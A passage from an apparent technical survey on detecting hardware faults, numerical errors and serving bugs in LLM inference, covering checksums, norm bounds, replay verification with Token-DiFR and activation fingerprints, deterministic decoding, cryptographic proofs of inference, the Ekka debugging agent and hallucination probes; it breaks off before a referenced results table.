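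*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a 60-million-parameter model trained with faults in its matrix multiplications. Only flips in exponent bits measurably affected the model's final error.

Huang and colleagues ran Phi's narrowing multiplications in an 8-bit integer format to exploit the robustness of integers. On ARC, accuracy with a fault rose from 81.8% to 83.0%, but accuracy without a fault fell from 85.2% to 84.4%. At those figures, the change raises overall accuracy only if faults occur in more than about four inferences in ten, and real chips fail far less often than that.

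They also tested a larger mixture-of-experts (MoE) model from the Phi family, with 41.9 billion parameters. An MoE model divides some of its weights into groups, called experts, and a small component called the router selects a few of them for each token. Activation errors did about as much damage as in the ordinary Phi model. Weight errors did less damage, because only 20–30% of the experts were active and an error in an idle expert has no effect. A single error in the router can make it select the wrong experts, but the router contains less than 0.1% of the weights.

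Memory protection can often correct a single flipped bit, so the researchers also flipped two bits in the same weight. Phi's average accuracy over all 13 tasks was 61.9% with two flips and 64.0% with one.

### Faults in the GPU's instructions

LLMFI changes the model's numbers, while Chai and colleagues worked at a lower level, flipping bits in the registers that GPU instructions read. These registers also hold memory addresses, which explains why so many of their runs crashed. Of the 200 cases of silent corruption they examined, 89% came from wrong numerical values. In the other 11%, a wrong address made the GPU read or write the wrong place in memory.

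The two studies agree that flips in the highest exponent bit and errors close to the output are dangerous. Flipping the highest exponent bit silently changed the output in up to 24% of Chai and colleagues' runs, compared with less than 1% for low-order bits. The component that computes the logits was the most vulnerable in every model, and normalisation was the least.

The two studies disagree about which layers are most vulnerable. In Llama 3.2-3B, Chai and colleagues found that the first layer was the most vulnerable, with an error rate of nearly 30%, while later layers were much safer. Other models had vulnerable layers at the start, in the middle and towards the end. Chai and colleagues tested smaller models, with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters, and counted any changed token as an error, whereas Huang and colleagues counted wrong answers. The rule that the last layers are the most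 exposed may therefore not hold for other models, and engineers who want to protect only some layers would have to test their own models.

### Checking a matrix product by its sums

Most of the arithmetic in an inference is matrix multiplication, which is easy to check. If *C* = *AB*, the column sums of *C* must equal the column sums of *A* multiplied by *B*. For example, if *A* = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and *B* = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], then *C* = [[19, 22], [43, 50]].

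- The column sums of *A* are (4, 6).
- Multiplying them by *B* gives (4 × 5 + 6 × 7, 4 × 6 + 6 × 8) = (62, 72).
- The column sums of *C* are (19 + 43, 22 + 50) = (62, 72), so the check passes.

Now suppose a fault turns the 50 into 58. The second column of *C* then adds up to 80 instead of 72, so it must contain an error. The rows should add up to 41 and 93, but the second row now adds up to 101. The incorrect column and row cross at the damaged entry, and both sums are 8 too high, so the software can repair the entry by subtracting 8. Row sums also expose errors that cancel out within a column, as when 22 becomes 14 and 50 becomes 58.

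This method, called algorithm-based fault tolerance, dates from 1984. It adds less than 0.1% to the arithmetic of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. The slowdown is much larger because the GPU has to read more data from memory, and memory reads are often the bottleneck in LLM inference. Checksums also do not readily extend to non-linear steps such as the softmax, and Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues had to leave out the multiplications inside attention because an optimised routine merges them with other steps.

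### Why rounding hides small errors

In the example, the sums matched exactly because all the numbers were small integers. With floating-point numbers, the two sums involve adding and rounding in a different order, so they differ slightly even on a healthy chip. The software therefore needs a threshold, and any error below it goes unnoticed.

The classical formula sets the threshold at *Ku*, where *K* is the number of products summed in each entry and *u* is the relative size of one rounding step. The formula holds only if *Ku* is at most 0.01. For *K* = 4,096, *Ku* is about 0.0005 in FP32 but about 32 in BF16, so the formula gives no usable threshold for BF16, the format that most LLMs run in.

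Khosla measured a threshold instead. He multiplied 20,000 pairs of random 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in BF16 on a healthy GPU and recorded the mismatch for every row. From these he estimated the threshold at which a healthy GPU would raise one false alarm per million multiplications. Then he flipped bits in the results:

| Flipped bit | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Sign | 78% |
| Exponent | 76% |
| Four highest mantissa bits | 5% |
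| Three lowest mantissa bits | 0% |

Whether the check catches a bit flip depends on how much the flip changes the number. In these matrices, a typical entry of the product is about 21, and the threshold is an error of about 13. BF16 rounds numbers between 16 and 32 to the nearest 0.125, and a row sum contains 4,096 such roundings, so an error in a single entry has to be large enough to distinguish from their combined effect. A sign flip that turns 21 into −21 creates an error of 42, which the check catches, but one that turns 5 into −5 creates an error of only 10, which it misses. Flips in the lowest mantissa bits change a number by at most about 3%, which is far below the threshold for a typical entry.

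Adding up fewer numbers at a time helps the check catch faults. An earlier version of Khosla's check combined the whole matrix into a single sum, and it caught none of 1,800 samples with sign or mantissa flips. Lowering the threshold would not help, because rounding alone would then trigger the check.

An error can also go undetected if it is so large that the mismatch is no longer a finite number, because an ordinary comparison with the threshold can then fail to flag it. Khosla's own analysis code had this bug, which understated the detection rate in some tests by up to 14 percentage points.

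Errors from real faulty chips are harder to catch than random bit flips. Ma and colleagues tried checksums on 15 defective machines, and the checksums missed the corruption on 14, even in FP32. They think the errors were too small to distinguish from rounding. In their training study, Altenbernd and colleagues give a different explanation, that the faults were probably outside the matrix multiplication circuits.

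Most of the small errors that checks miss are harmless, but some can make a correct answer wrong. Yamamoto and Matsuura flipped the highest mantissa bit of a single cached number, which changes it by a quarter to a half. This made 3.8% of correct answers wrong on a hard multiple-choice test, compared with 1.5% when only the batch changed. Nearly half of the wrong answers lacked the required closing tag, so a simple format check would catch them, but the others looked normal.

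Integer arithmetic has no rounding, so the two sums compared in a checksum test match exactly unless an error has occurred. *ReaLM* applies checksums to integer calculations and uses a threshold to ignore errors too small to affect the model's performance, rather than to allow for rounding.

### Norm bounds and range checks

Another check takes less computation but tests only whether a result is impossibly large. Each entry of *C* is the dot product of a row *a* of *A* and a column *b* of *B*. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |*a* · *b*| ≤ ‖*a*‖‖*b*‖, where ‖*a*‖ is the length of *a* (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). In the example, the longest row of *A* is (3, 4), with length 5, and the longest column of *B* is (6, 8), with length 10, so no entry of *C* can exceed 50.

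A fault that turns the 50 into 58 breaks the bound, but the check misses a 50 that becomes 42, a 19 that becomes 49 and any flipped sign. The check misses even larger errors in real models, because the bound is exact only when the row and column point in the same direction. For random vectors with 4,096 entries, the product is typically about 1/64 of the bound, so an error would have to make a typical entry about 64 times larger to exceed it.

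Range checks work in a similar way but take their limits from experience. Engineers run the model on normal inputs, record the lowest and highest activations in each layer, and treat anything outside that range as an error. In the version described in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), the software replaces such a value with zero:

*r*(*x*) = *x* if *T*_low ≤ *x* ≤ *T*_up, and 0 otherwise.

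If a layer's activations normally lie between −6 and 8, setting out-of-range values to 0 removes an erroneous 6.8 × 10³⁷ but misses a 5 that should have been a 2. *RangeGuard* (2026) describes a method called Ranger that also keeps activations within measured ranges to suppress extreme values. Most research on protecting neural networks from hardware faults has dealt with image classifiers, so the detection rates it reports do not carry over to LLMs.

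### Generating the first token twice

Huang and colleagues propose a check for the stage most vulnerable to faults. After the model reads the prompt and produces its first token, it processes the last input token again, using the KV cache, to produce the first token a second time. If the two tokens differ, the software discards the run and starts again. The check takes little compute because it reprocesses one token instead of the whole prompt.

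If a fault has damaged the cache, both attempts use the same damaged context and may produce the same wrong token. The method also requires greedy decoding or a fixed seed. Like any repeated run, it can miss a permanent chip fault or raise a false alarm when two tokens have nearly equal scores.

### How well the checks work

The published results can't be ranked against each other because they measure different things. Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues counted detected faults in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and in the router of an MoE model. Huang and colleagues measured how much lost accuracy their selective checksums recovered. They also measured the share of harmful faults during prefill and the first token that their double generation caught. Yamamoto and Matsuura tested a checksum on the stored bits of shared cache blocks.

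| Check | What it caught | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksums in all linear layers | Baseline for norm bounds | None | 6–13% slower |
| Norm bounds in all linear layers | 99% as many faults as checksums | None | Less than 5% slower |
| Norm bounds in an MoE router | 55% as many faults as checksums | None reported | Not measured |
| Checksums in selected layers | 80–90% of the lost accuracy | Not reported | About 31% of the arithmetic under full protection |
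| First token generated twice | 82% of harmful faults | Not reported | First token 3.4% later |
| Checksum of cached blocks | All 120 flips | None | Negligible |

Norm bounds do almost as well as checksums in ordinary models. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest this is because the checksum thresholds were also very loose, so both methods caught mainly large errors from exponent flips. This fits Khosla's finding that checksums miss nearly all mantissa flips.

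A router needs a more sensitive check because a small error can change which experts it selects. The router in the test had only eight outputs, so its checksum threshold, which depends on the number of outputs, was probably tighter. The norm bound does not tighten when there are fewer outputs.

Huang and colleagues' selective checksums cover only the multiplications that shorten the list of activations or leave its length unchanged. The overhead in the table was estimated by counting operations, not measured, so extra memory reads could make the check slower than estimated.

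The cached-block check does so well because cached numbers should not change after the software stores them. It can therefore compare the bits exactly, without allowing for rounding. Like ECC memory, though, it cannot detect numbers that were already wrong when stored.

### Small corruptions are the ones that get through

Training provides the clearest evidence of how much the size of a corruption matters. Xia and colleagues protected the forward pass with two checks. The first recomputes the queries and keys, the numbers that determine how strongly attention weighs each token, and compares short summaries of the original and recomputed values bit for bit. The second measures how much selected layers change the overall size of the activations and compares this across six GPUs running the same model on different text.

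The researchers flipped four bits in each of 10, 1,000 or 100,000 activations at a time. The two checks together caught the following shares:

| Corrupted activations | Llama 3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 69% |
| 100,000 | 86% | 78% |

They raised one false alarm in 1,628 steps without a fault, and slowed training by 1.7% for Llama and 6.8% for Qwen.

The first check found every corruption, however small, in the part of the model it recomputes, and all the misses occurred outside that part. The same GPU repeats the same operations in the same order, so healthy results match exactly and the check needs no threshold. Faults in queries and keys most need this kind of check, because the softmax shrinks them until they barely show in later layers, yet they caused the most lasting damage to training.

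The second check has to allow for normal differences between GPUs. In a separate test on Llama, the check's strictest setting caught all 48 small corruptions but also flagged 33 of 200 healthy steps. Raising the threshold by half cut the false alarms to 3, but the check then caught only 17 of the 48. Exact recomputation avoids this trade-off, but the GPU has to do the protected work twice.

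## Verifying an inference by running it again

Arithmetic checks cover only the operations engineers have chosen to protect, but replaying an answer afterwards can expose errors anywhere in the inference, including bugs in the serving software. The provider, who runs the model, gives a verifier the input and output. The verifier passes both through a trusted copy of the model and measures how far the output departs from what that copy would have produced. If the difference is larger than the numerical noise between error-free runs, the verifier flags the output.

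### One pass over a finished answer

Replaying an answer takes less GPU time than generating it because the verifier already has the whole text. During generation, the model must finish one token before it can start the next, and the GPU must read the weights from memory again at every step. The verifier computes the logits for all positions in one parallel pass, as in prefill. According to Karvonen and colleagues, prefill often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as decode. Gond and colleagues timed such passes on an 8-billion-parameter model and found that short passes took up to 0.75 milliseconds per token, while a pass over 512 tokens took 0.05 milliseconds per token.

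The verifier checks each token against the trusted copy's prediction given the provider's preceding text, so one harmless difference doesn't make the rest of the answer look wrong. If the provider wrote "Queens, New York" where the trusted copy would have written "New York City", the verifier counts one mismatch and continues from "Queens".

The verifier needs the weights, the number format, the sampling settings and everything the model processed, including hidden instructions and tool results. On some servers, a small model drafts several tokens, which the large model then accepts or rejects. To replay those answers, the verifier also needs a record of what happened to each token.

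### Scoring tokens with a shared seed

Token-DiFR, which Karvonen and colleagues published in November 2025, also uses the provider's random seed. For each position in the answer, the verifier does the following:

1. It computes the logits from the preceding text.
2. It uses the seed to recreate the random noise that the provider added to each logit. This noise follows the Gumbel distribution, which makes picking the highest total equivalent to sampling from the softmax probabilities.
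3. It adds the noise, multiplied by the temperature, to the logits. The token with the highest total is the verifier's token.
4. It subtracts the total of the token that the provider claims to have sampled from the total of its own token.

The result is the score

δ = (*ℓ*ᵥ + *T* *g*ᵥ) − (*ℓ*꜀ + *T* *g*꜀),

where *ℓ* is a logit, *g* the noise and *T* the temperature, and the subscripts stand for the verifier's token and the claimed one. If both are the same token, δ is zero.

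Take the customer-service example again, at temperature 1 and with made-up noise:

| Token | Logit | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.20 | 2.70 |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 1.34 | 2.69 |
| Ask a question | 1.0 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

The verifier's token is the one for looking up the order. If the provider escalated the case, δ is 2.70 − 2.69 = 0.01, which is probably harmless. Escalation would score highest if the provider's GPU computed the top logit as 2.484, the next number down in BF16. If the provider denied the request, δ is 2.70 − (−0.50) = 3.20, far more than a rounding step could explain.

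Even so, one large score does not prove a fault. In healthy runs of Llama 3.1 8B, 99.9% of tokens scored at most 0.12 and 99.99% at most 1.93, but a few scored above 4. These figures exclude another 0.04% of tokens, for which δ was infinite. This can happen because servers often sample only from the most probable tokens, and rounding can push a token just outside the verifier's limit. Karvonen and colleagues therefore cap extreme scores and average δ over many tokens.

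### What Token-DiFR detects

The researchers generated answers to 2,000 prompts with three models, both correctly and with deliberate errors. Two of the errors involved quantization, storing numbers in fewer bits to save memory. In a simulated bug, the software ignored the logits for 1% of tokens and picked one of the top two candidates at random.

For two of the models, the table gives the share of tokens that matched the verifier's. The last column gives the smallest batch of tokens that separated faulty from healthy runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B almost perfectly, with at most 1% false alarms. The baseline for normal noise in that column came from healthy runs on two GPU types.

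| Provider's run | Llama 3.1 8B: match | Qwen3-30B-A3B: match | Qwen3-30B-A3B: tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, same GPU type | 99% | Nearly 100% | – |
| Correct, different GPU type | 99% | 97% | – |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 85% | 300 |
| Weights in 4 bits | 92% | 93% | 1,000 |
| KV cache in 8 bits | 97% | 96% | 10,000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 97% | 99% | Not detected with 10,000 |
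| Random choice for 1% of tokens | 99% | 99% | Not detected by the average |

Most tokens match even with the wrong seed, because one token is often so probable that the noise makes no difference. For the same reason, small errors take many tokens to detect. On the two 8-billion-parameter models, Token-DiFR needed 100 to 500 tokens to detect large errors and at most a few thousand to detect small ones.

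Averaging works poorly for finding a rare bug because the unaffected tokens dilute the few affected ones. Karvonen and colleagues used only the most extreme scores, roughly the top one in 10,000, and detected the random-choice bug on Qwen3-30B-A3B with 10,000 tokens. They recommend using several such statistics together.

One of these is cross-entropy, which measures how improbable the claimed tokens are under the verifier's model. It requires no seed and detected the temperature error that Token-DiFR missed, but it needs five to ten times as much data to detect some errors, such as quantization. A provider could also use one error to hide another, because quantization makes the chosen tokens look less probable and a lower temperature makes them look more probable. Token-DiFR still detected the quantization when the two were combined.

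### Different machines, different noise

The weak results for Qwen3-30B-A3B come from mixing GPU types. When provider and verifier both used H200 GPUs, only one token in a thousand scored above 0.01 in a correct run. When the provider used an older A100, one in a thousand scored above 4.02. In the faulty run with an 8-bit cache on an H200, that threshold was only 1.80, so the correct A100 run had larger extreme scores than the faulty H200 run. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, and rounding differences may have changed which experts it used. Once the verifier matched the provider's GPU type, number of GPUs and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the smallest errors.

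Software also affects how closely two runs match. A correct run of the same model in Hugging Face's software matched the vLLM verifier on only 95% of tokens, and its scores were at least as high as those with an 8-bit cache. Karvonen and colleagues left such runs out of their main baseline because counting them as normal would have hidden real errors. They argue that users must decide which differences to accept.

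In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) give an example of how large these differences can be. They asked one model whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup, which England won unbeaten. The model gave "No" a probability of 62% on an A100 with the serving program SGLang, but gave "Yes" 56% on an H100 with TensorRT-LLM. Under greedy decoding, the second system gives the wrong answer even though no fault has occurred.

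These differences also form stable patterns. With greedy decoding, Wimbauer and colleagues could perfectly identify the serving program, the attention routine and the GPU type from a model's answers, using as few as 113 prompts. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a method for auditing providers, distinguishes a swapped model, which shifts the logits systematically, from numerical noise, which varies from run to run. Wimbauer and colleagues' results suggest that this distinction is less clear in practice, because the equipment determines part of the noise. A larger sample will not average that part out, so a verifier on different equipment can conclude with high confidence that a healthy provider is faulty.

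### Activation fingerprints

Comparing tokens can miss errors, because a faulty run often picks the same token as a correct one. A verifier can detect errors sooner by comparing activations, but the provider would have to store thousands of numbers per token. Storing fingerprints of the activations instead reduces this to a few bytes.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the last layer. This record takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for storing the activations directly. LOGIC, another method from 2025, records the 20 highest log-probabilities at sampled positions. The verifier runs the answer through the model again and compares its own values with the record.

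Activation-DiFR, also by Karvonen and colleagues, multiplies the list of activations by a few random rows of numbers that provider and verifier generate from a shared seed. For the activations (3, 1, −2, 4) and the row (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the fingerprint is 1.5 − 0.5 − 1 + 2 = 2. If a fault turns the 4 into a 5, the fingerprint becomes 2.5. With only one row, changes to the activations can cancel out and leave the fingerprint the same, but with several rows the distance between two fingerprints roughly reflects the distance between the full lists.

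This method needed 2 to 4 tokens to detect 4-bit weights and about 16 to detect an 8-bit cache on Qwen3-30B-A3B. To detect the 8-bit cache almost perfectly, it needed 0.3 bytes per token on matching GPUs, while *TOPLOC* needed 0.6. With the provider on an A100 and the verifier on an H200, it needed 7.25 bytes per token and *TOPLOC* needed 32.

*TOPLOC* reports 100% accuracy in detecting changed models, prompts or number formats. Karvonen and colleagues object that its single alarm threshold for all models is too loose to detect quantization. In their own comparison, they fitted a threshold to each model.

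Rounding also limits how small an error a verifier can detect in activations. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that recomputes recorded activations a few layers at a time, and reports that the discrepancies grew with the number of layers. In BF16 the discrepancies were large enough to hide an attacker's changes, but in FP32 they were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller.

A more basic limit is that fingerprints only prove the text and the activations are consistent. A provider could write an answer with a cheaper model, run the right model over it once and record perfect fingerprints. Fingerprints can also miss accidental errors in picking a token from the logits, because that step comes after the activations. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests with at most 1% false alarms, Activation-DiFR did no better than chance at detecting a wrong seed or temperature. It would probably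 also have missed Anthropic's top-k bug, which dropped the most probable token after the model had computed it correctly. Token-DiFR checks the chosen token directly.

### Making runs exactly repeatable

If healthy runs always gave identical results, the verifier would need no threshold, and a single differing bit would be an alarm. Thinking Machines' fixed-order routines, called batch-invariant, achieve this on a fixed combination of hardware and software. Gond and colleagues measured the cost of this approach:

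- The batch-invariant matrix multiplication reached 194 trillion operations per second, compared with 527 trillion for the standard routine.
- SGLang processed 24–36% fewer tokens per second in its deterministic mode.
- When one request that needed repeatable output joined ten that did not, the whole batch had to use the slow routines. Total output fell to 415 tokens per second, compared with 931 when all eleven ran normally.

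Their alternative, LLM-42, generates tokens with the fast routines and then corrects any that rounding has changed:

1. The server decodes a block of tokens, typically 32 to 64, in the normal way.
2. It processes the block again in one pass. This pass always covers the same number of tokens, so the GPU always adds in the same order.
3. If all the tokens match, the server releases them to the user.
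4. At the first mismatch, it keeps the verified token, discards everything after it and resumes decoding from there.
5. It replaces the KV cache entries for the block with those from the second pass, so that small differences cannot affect later tokens.

The second pass adds little overhead because it runs in parallel, and mismatches are rare. When every request needed deterministic output, the server recomputed at most 11% of tokens, and less than 3% in most tests. In the test with eleven requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second. With all requests deterministic, it was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads and 6% slower on the other.

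LLM-42 is designed for repeatability, but it should also repair some hardware errors. If a one-off fault during decoding changes a token, the second pass will normally produce a different token, which replaces the first. But the server would treat the mismatch as ordinary rounding, so nobody would learn of the fault. A permanent fault may affect both passes.

### Proofs for verifiers without the weights

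Customers of closed models such as Claude can't rerun an inference because they don't have the weights, the hidden instructions or, usually, the seed (Song, 2026, *FlashProve-Next*). A cryptographic proof lets them check an answer without these. The provider publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of weights, and then proves for each answer that a model with those weights produced the text. The proof expresses the inference as equations between whole numbers, and the verifier checks random combinations of them. This is similar to using a column sum to check a whole column of a matrix product, but an incorrectly computed answer has a negligible chance of passing.

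Proofs used to be impractically slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a time of 803 seconds for zkLLM to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At one proof per token, a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days. Two systems from November 2026 have made that estimate outdated. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, and Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes a system that proves whole replies.

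| System | Model | What it proves | Proving time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | One pass | 803 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4, 400 billion parameters | Next token after a 1,024-token prompt | 58.8 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | Whole reply, 4,096 tokens with the prompt | 92.5 seconds |

*Maverick* (2026) reports the FlashProve time and also says that checking the proof takes about 21 seconds. According to Solberg, FlashProve needs only about 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens in batches of 24. A Sable proof costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices, and a single processor core can check it in 19 seconds. But the 135-megabyte proof file reveals some information about the weights, which FlashProve keeps hidden, so Sable suits open models or trusted auditors.

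Sable and FlashProve both still take much longer than the inference itself. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as its own inference software and about 90 times as long as a fast commercial setup. According to Song, FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as prefill on an ordinary server.

In both systems, the proofs also apply to a modified model that uses only integers, which avoids rounding differences. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same token as the BF16 original at 86.3% of positions. For two newer Qwen models, Sable's integer versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard tests. A provider has to serve the integer version to its customers, or the proof will not match what they received.

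A full proof is the only method here that would reliably expose a single bit flip in a customer's answer. If the flip changed a token that the proof covers, no valid proof of the answer exists. Cheaper proofs give up this advantage by checking only samples:

- *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) divides a run of a 70-billion-parameter model into 163 parts and proves five of them, three chosen at random. The chance of picking one particular bad part is 3 in 161, or about 2%.
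- Song's system checks samples of the provider's ordinary floating-point computation. At its default setting, it accepts answers in which just under half the computation is wrong, because it aims to catch providers who cut costs.
- *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) checks only the activations along a sampled path through the model. The provider's part takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for zkLLM on a 7-billion-parameter model.

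In *Maverick*, the customer's computer sends the large matrix multiplications to the server and checks the results against a summary of the weights, which takes up 3.3 gigabytes for a model of about 400 gigabytes. The server does no extra work, but the customer's computer has to take part in the whole inference.

### Testing a provider from outside

Many companies serve the same open models, and their versions can differ considerably. Karvonen and colleagues cite tests in which Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K2, compared how other companies' versions of the model used tools. Some were only 61–72% similar to Moonshot's reference. The measure is coarse, but it covers tool use, which is the behaviour that matters most for agents.

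If a model's weights are open, a customer can apply Token-DiFR without the provider's help by requesting greedy answers, which involve no random noise. Karvonen and colleagues tested five providers of Llama 3.1 8B this way, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's answers were close to the BF16 reference, and Silicon Flow's resembled those of an 8-bit model, as advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the gap. A high score therefore shows that the provider's setup differs from the reference but doesn't identify the difference. Greedy tests also miss errors that occur only during random sampling.

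Other tests statistically compare a provider's answers with a reference model's. Model Equality Testing checks whether two collections of answers could come from the same source, and needs only the text. According to Song, it fails when a provider substitutes another model on 20% of requests or fewer. The share of requests affected by Anthropic's misrouting bug stayed below that level, so a test of this kind would probably have missed it. The Rank-based Uniformity Test generates about 100 reference answers per prompt and checks where the provider's answer ranks among them. It could not reliably distinguish 8-bit models from the originals, whereas Token-DiFR does so within a few thousand tokens.

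### Which errors a replay can expose

Replay works best on persistent faults. A wrong number format, a broken sampling routine or a GPU that often miscalculates will affect many answers, so a verifier that replays randomly chosen answers will eventually check some of the affected ones, and the evidence adds up across answers. The rarer the fault, the larger the sample the verifier needs.

Rerunning an inference can reveal a fault only if the trusted copy doesn't share it. A verifier with the same version of vLLM would have repeated the attention bug behind the $100 sandwich order and found nothing wrong. A verifier should also build the input from the original messages, because reusing the provider's list of input tokens would hide a bad template or a missing first token. Different software avoids shared bugs but adds noise, as the Hugging Face runs show. A sensible compromise is to use matching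 software for most replays and independent software for some. The attention bug did enough damage that it should be detectable despite the extra noise.

A one-off bit flip is much harder to find. The verifier has to replay the answer that the flip damaged, and even then only one token may show the error. Suppose a flip makes the retailer's model write 51% instead of 15%. The wrong figure might score a δ of 3.2, but the rest of the answer follows normally from it and scores zero. Over 300 tokens, the average is about 0.01, the same as for a healthy chip with an 8-bit cache. The verifier could instead flag any answer with a token above 1.93, but at the rates for Llama 3.1 8B, including infinite scores, this would flag about 14% of undamaged 300-token answers. Exact repeatability removes this problem for the answers the verifier replays.

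Content errors pass all of these checks. The retailer's 13% growth rate, which came from dividing by the wrong quarter, has a δ of zero. So does the 25% rate from the old sales table, because the verifier has to give the model the same table to replay the run. A cryptographic proof would certify that the inference behind each figure ran correctly, even though both figures are wrong.

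## Using activations to locate faults and flag wrong answers

Replaying an answer can show that a serving system is faulty, but not which part is at fault. Engineers can narrow down the location by comparing activations from the suspect run with those from a correct run, part by part. A content error leaves no such difference between runs, so researchers instead look for activation patterns that tend to accompany wrong answers.

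### Finding the point where two runs diverge

Developers already compare activations by hand, but it is slow work. They needed three months to trace the bug behind the $100 sandwich order, according to Gu and colleagues. Ekka, the system these researchers built, uses an LLM agent to automate the comparison. An engineer gives it the model, some example prompts and the settings for two programs: the suspect one (the target) and a trusted one (the reference). It then works in three steps:

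1. **Matching components.** Two programs often divide the same model differently. vLLM computes the queries, keys and values for attention in one multiplication, while Hugging Face's software uses three. Names can also mislead. Both programs have a component called RotaryEmbedding, which handles token positions, but one calculates a rotation and the other applies it. The agent reads the code when a name is ambiguous.
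2. **Aligning activations.** The agent writes a short program that puts both sets of numbers into the same layout, for example by joining lists of 1,024, 512 and 512 numbers into one list of 2,048.
3. **Finding the divergence.** Ekka goes through the components in the order they ran, calculates an error ratio for each and looks for the first one where the ratio rises and stays high.

The error ratio is

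R = ‖X_T − Y_R‖ / (‖X_R − Y_R‖ + ε).

X_T and X_R are the outputs of the target and the reference in a low-precision format such as BF16, and Y_R is the reference's output in full precision, such as FP32. The bars denote the length of a vector, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The numerator measures the target's total error, from rounding and any bug, and the denominator measures the reference's error from rounding alone. A correct component should therefore have a ratio close to 1.

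Suppose an attention component should output (3.00, 1.00). In low precision, the reference gives (3.03, 1.04), which is off by (0.03, 0.04), a distance of 0.05. The target gives (3.60, 1.80), which is off by (0.60, 0.80), a distance of 1.00. The ratio is 1.00 / 0.05 = 20. With made-up figures for three more components, the comparison might look like this:

| Component, in order | Reference's error | Target's error | R |
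|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | 0.010 | 0.060 | 6 |
| Query, key and value multiplication | 0.020 | 0.021 | 1.05 |
| Attention | 0.050 | 1.000 | 20 |
| Multiplication after attention | 0.080 | 1.200 | 15 |

The first component's suspicious ratio probably comes from the agent lining up the numbers wrongly, because the second component uses the first one's output and has a normal ratio. The ratio stays high from attention onwards, but the last component may be working correctly on bad input, so attention is the most likely source of the fault. A fixed limit on the error would not work, because an error of 0.06 is six times the rounding error in the first component but less than the rounding error in the last.

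Ekka treats ratios above 1.5 as suspicious. Gu and colleagues tested this threshold on nine combinations of software and model without known bugs. In each, at least 99% of the ratios were 1.41 or lower. Across nine reproduced bugs, the faulty component's ratio ranged from 3.13 to 1,094. The sandwich-order bug had a ratio of 17.

### How well Ekka finds bugs

The researchers tested Ekka on 17 known bugs in vLLM and SGLang. Ekka listed the faulty component among its top three candidates in 80% of first attempts, and it did so for 88% of the bugs within five attempts. Each diagnosis cost about $30 using Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, Ekka found the cause of the sandwich-order bug in all five attempts. Two general-purpose coding agents were given the same model, bug report and test script; one found the cause once and the other never found it.

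Alignment was the hardest step to automate. When the agent wrote the alignment code in a single pass, it aligned about 7% of components correctly. Automatic checks, helper tools and a library of worked examples raised the share to about 88%.

The 80% figure applies to bugs that are fairly easy to reproduce. The researchers' survey contained 36 bugs in model code and low-level GPU routines, but they could use only 12 because the others needed different hardware, more memory, old software versions or features that Ekka did not support. Five bugs that users reported later brought the test set to 17. Ekka also diagnosed four new bugs, including faults in a speech recognition model and an image generator. One of the four is also in the test set, so Ekka's record covers 20 different bugs.

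Ekka can only locate a bug that recurs and is absent from the reference. Gu and colleagues consider it less suitable for scheduling and concurrency bugs, faulty hardware and performance problems. Many bugs in the serving program's general machinery, the largest group in their survey, are of these kinds. Anthropic's top-k bug would probably also have been difficult to locate with Ekka because it was intermittent.

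### Training a probe to recognise wrong answers

A linear probe is one way to look for content errors, such as dividing by the wrong quarter. It is a small classifier that converts a list of activations into an estimated probability of error:

p = σ(w · h + b).

Here *h* is the list of activations for one token at one layer, and *w* and *b* are the probe's weights and offset. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number into one between 0 and 1. To train the probe, researchers label answers as right or wrong and save the model's activations for each. They then adjust *w* and *b*, without changing the model, until *p* is high for wrong answers and low for right ones.

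Suppose a probe has *w* = (2, −3) and *b* = 0.5. For the activations (1.0, 0.5), the sum is 2 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 1, so *p* is 73%. For (0.2, 0.9), the sum is −1.8, so *p* is 14%. The calculation adds almost no compute to an inference.

Researchers usually report a probe's quality as AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen wrong answer higher than a randomly chosen right one. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

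### Flagging invented names

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model is still writing. They had several models write long, detailed answers to factual questions. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name or date and labelled it as supported or unsupported. The probe scores each token using activations from a layer near the end of the model, and a name's score is the highest among its tokens.

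The probe was compared with semantic entropy, which estimates uncertainty by sampling several answers, grouping them by meaning and measuring how widely they are spread across the groups. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B. The probe's training data contained no medical answers or mathematics problems.

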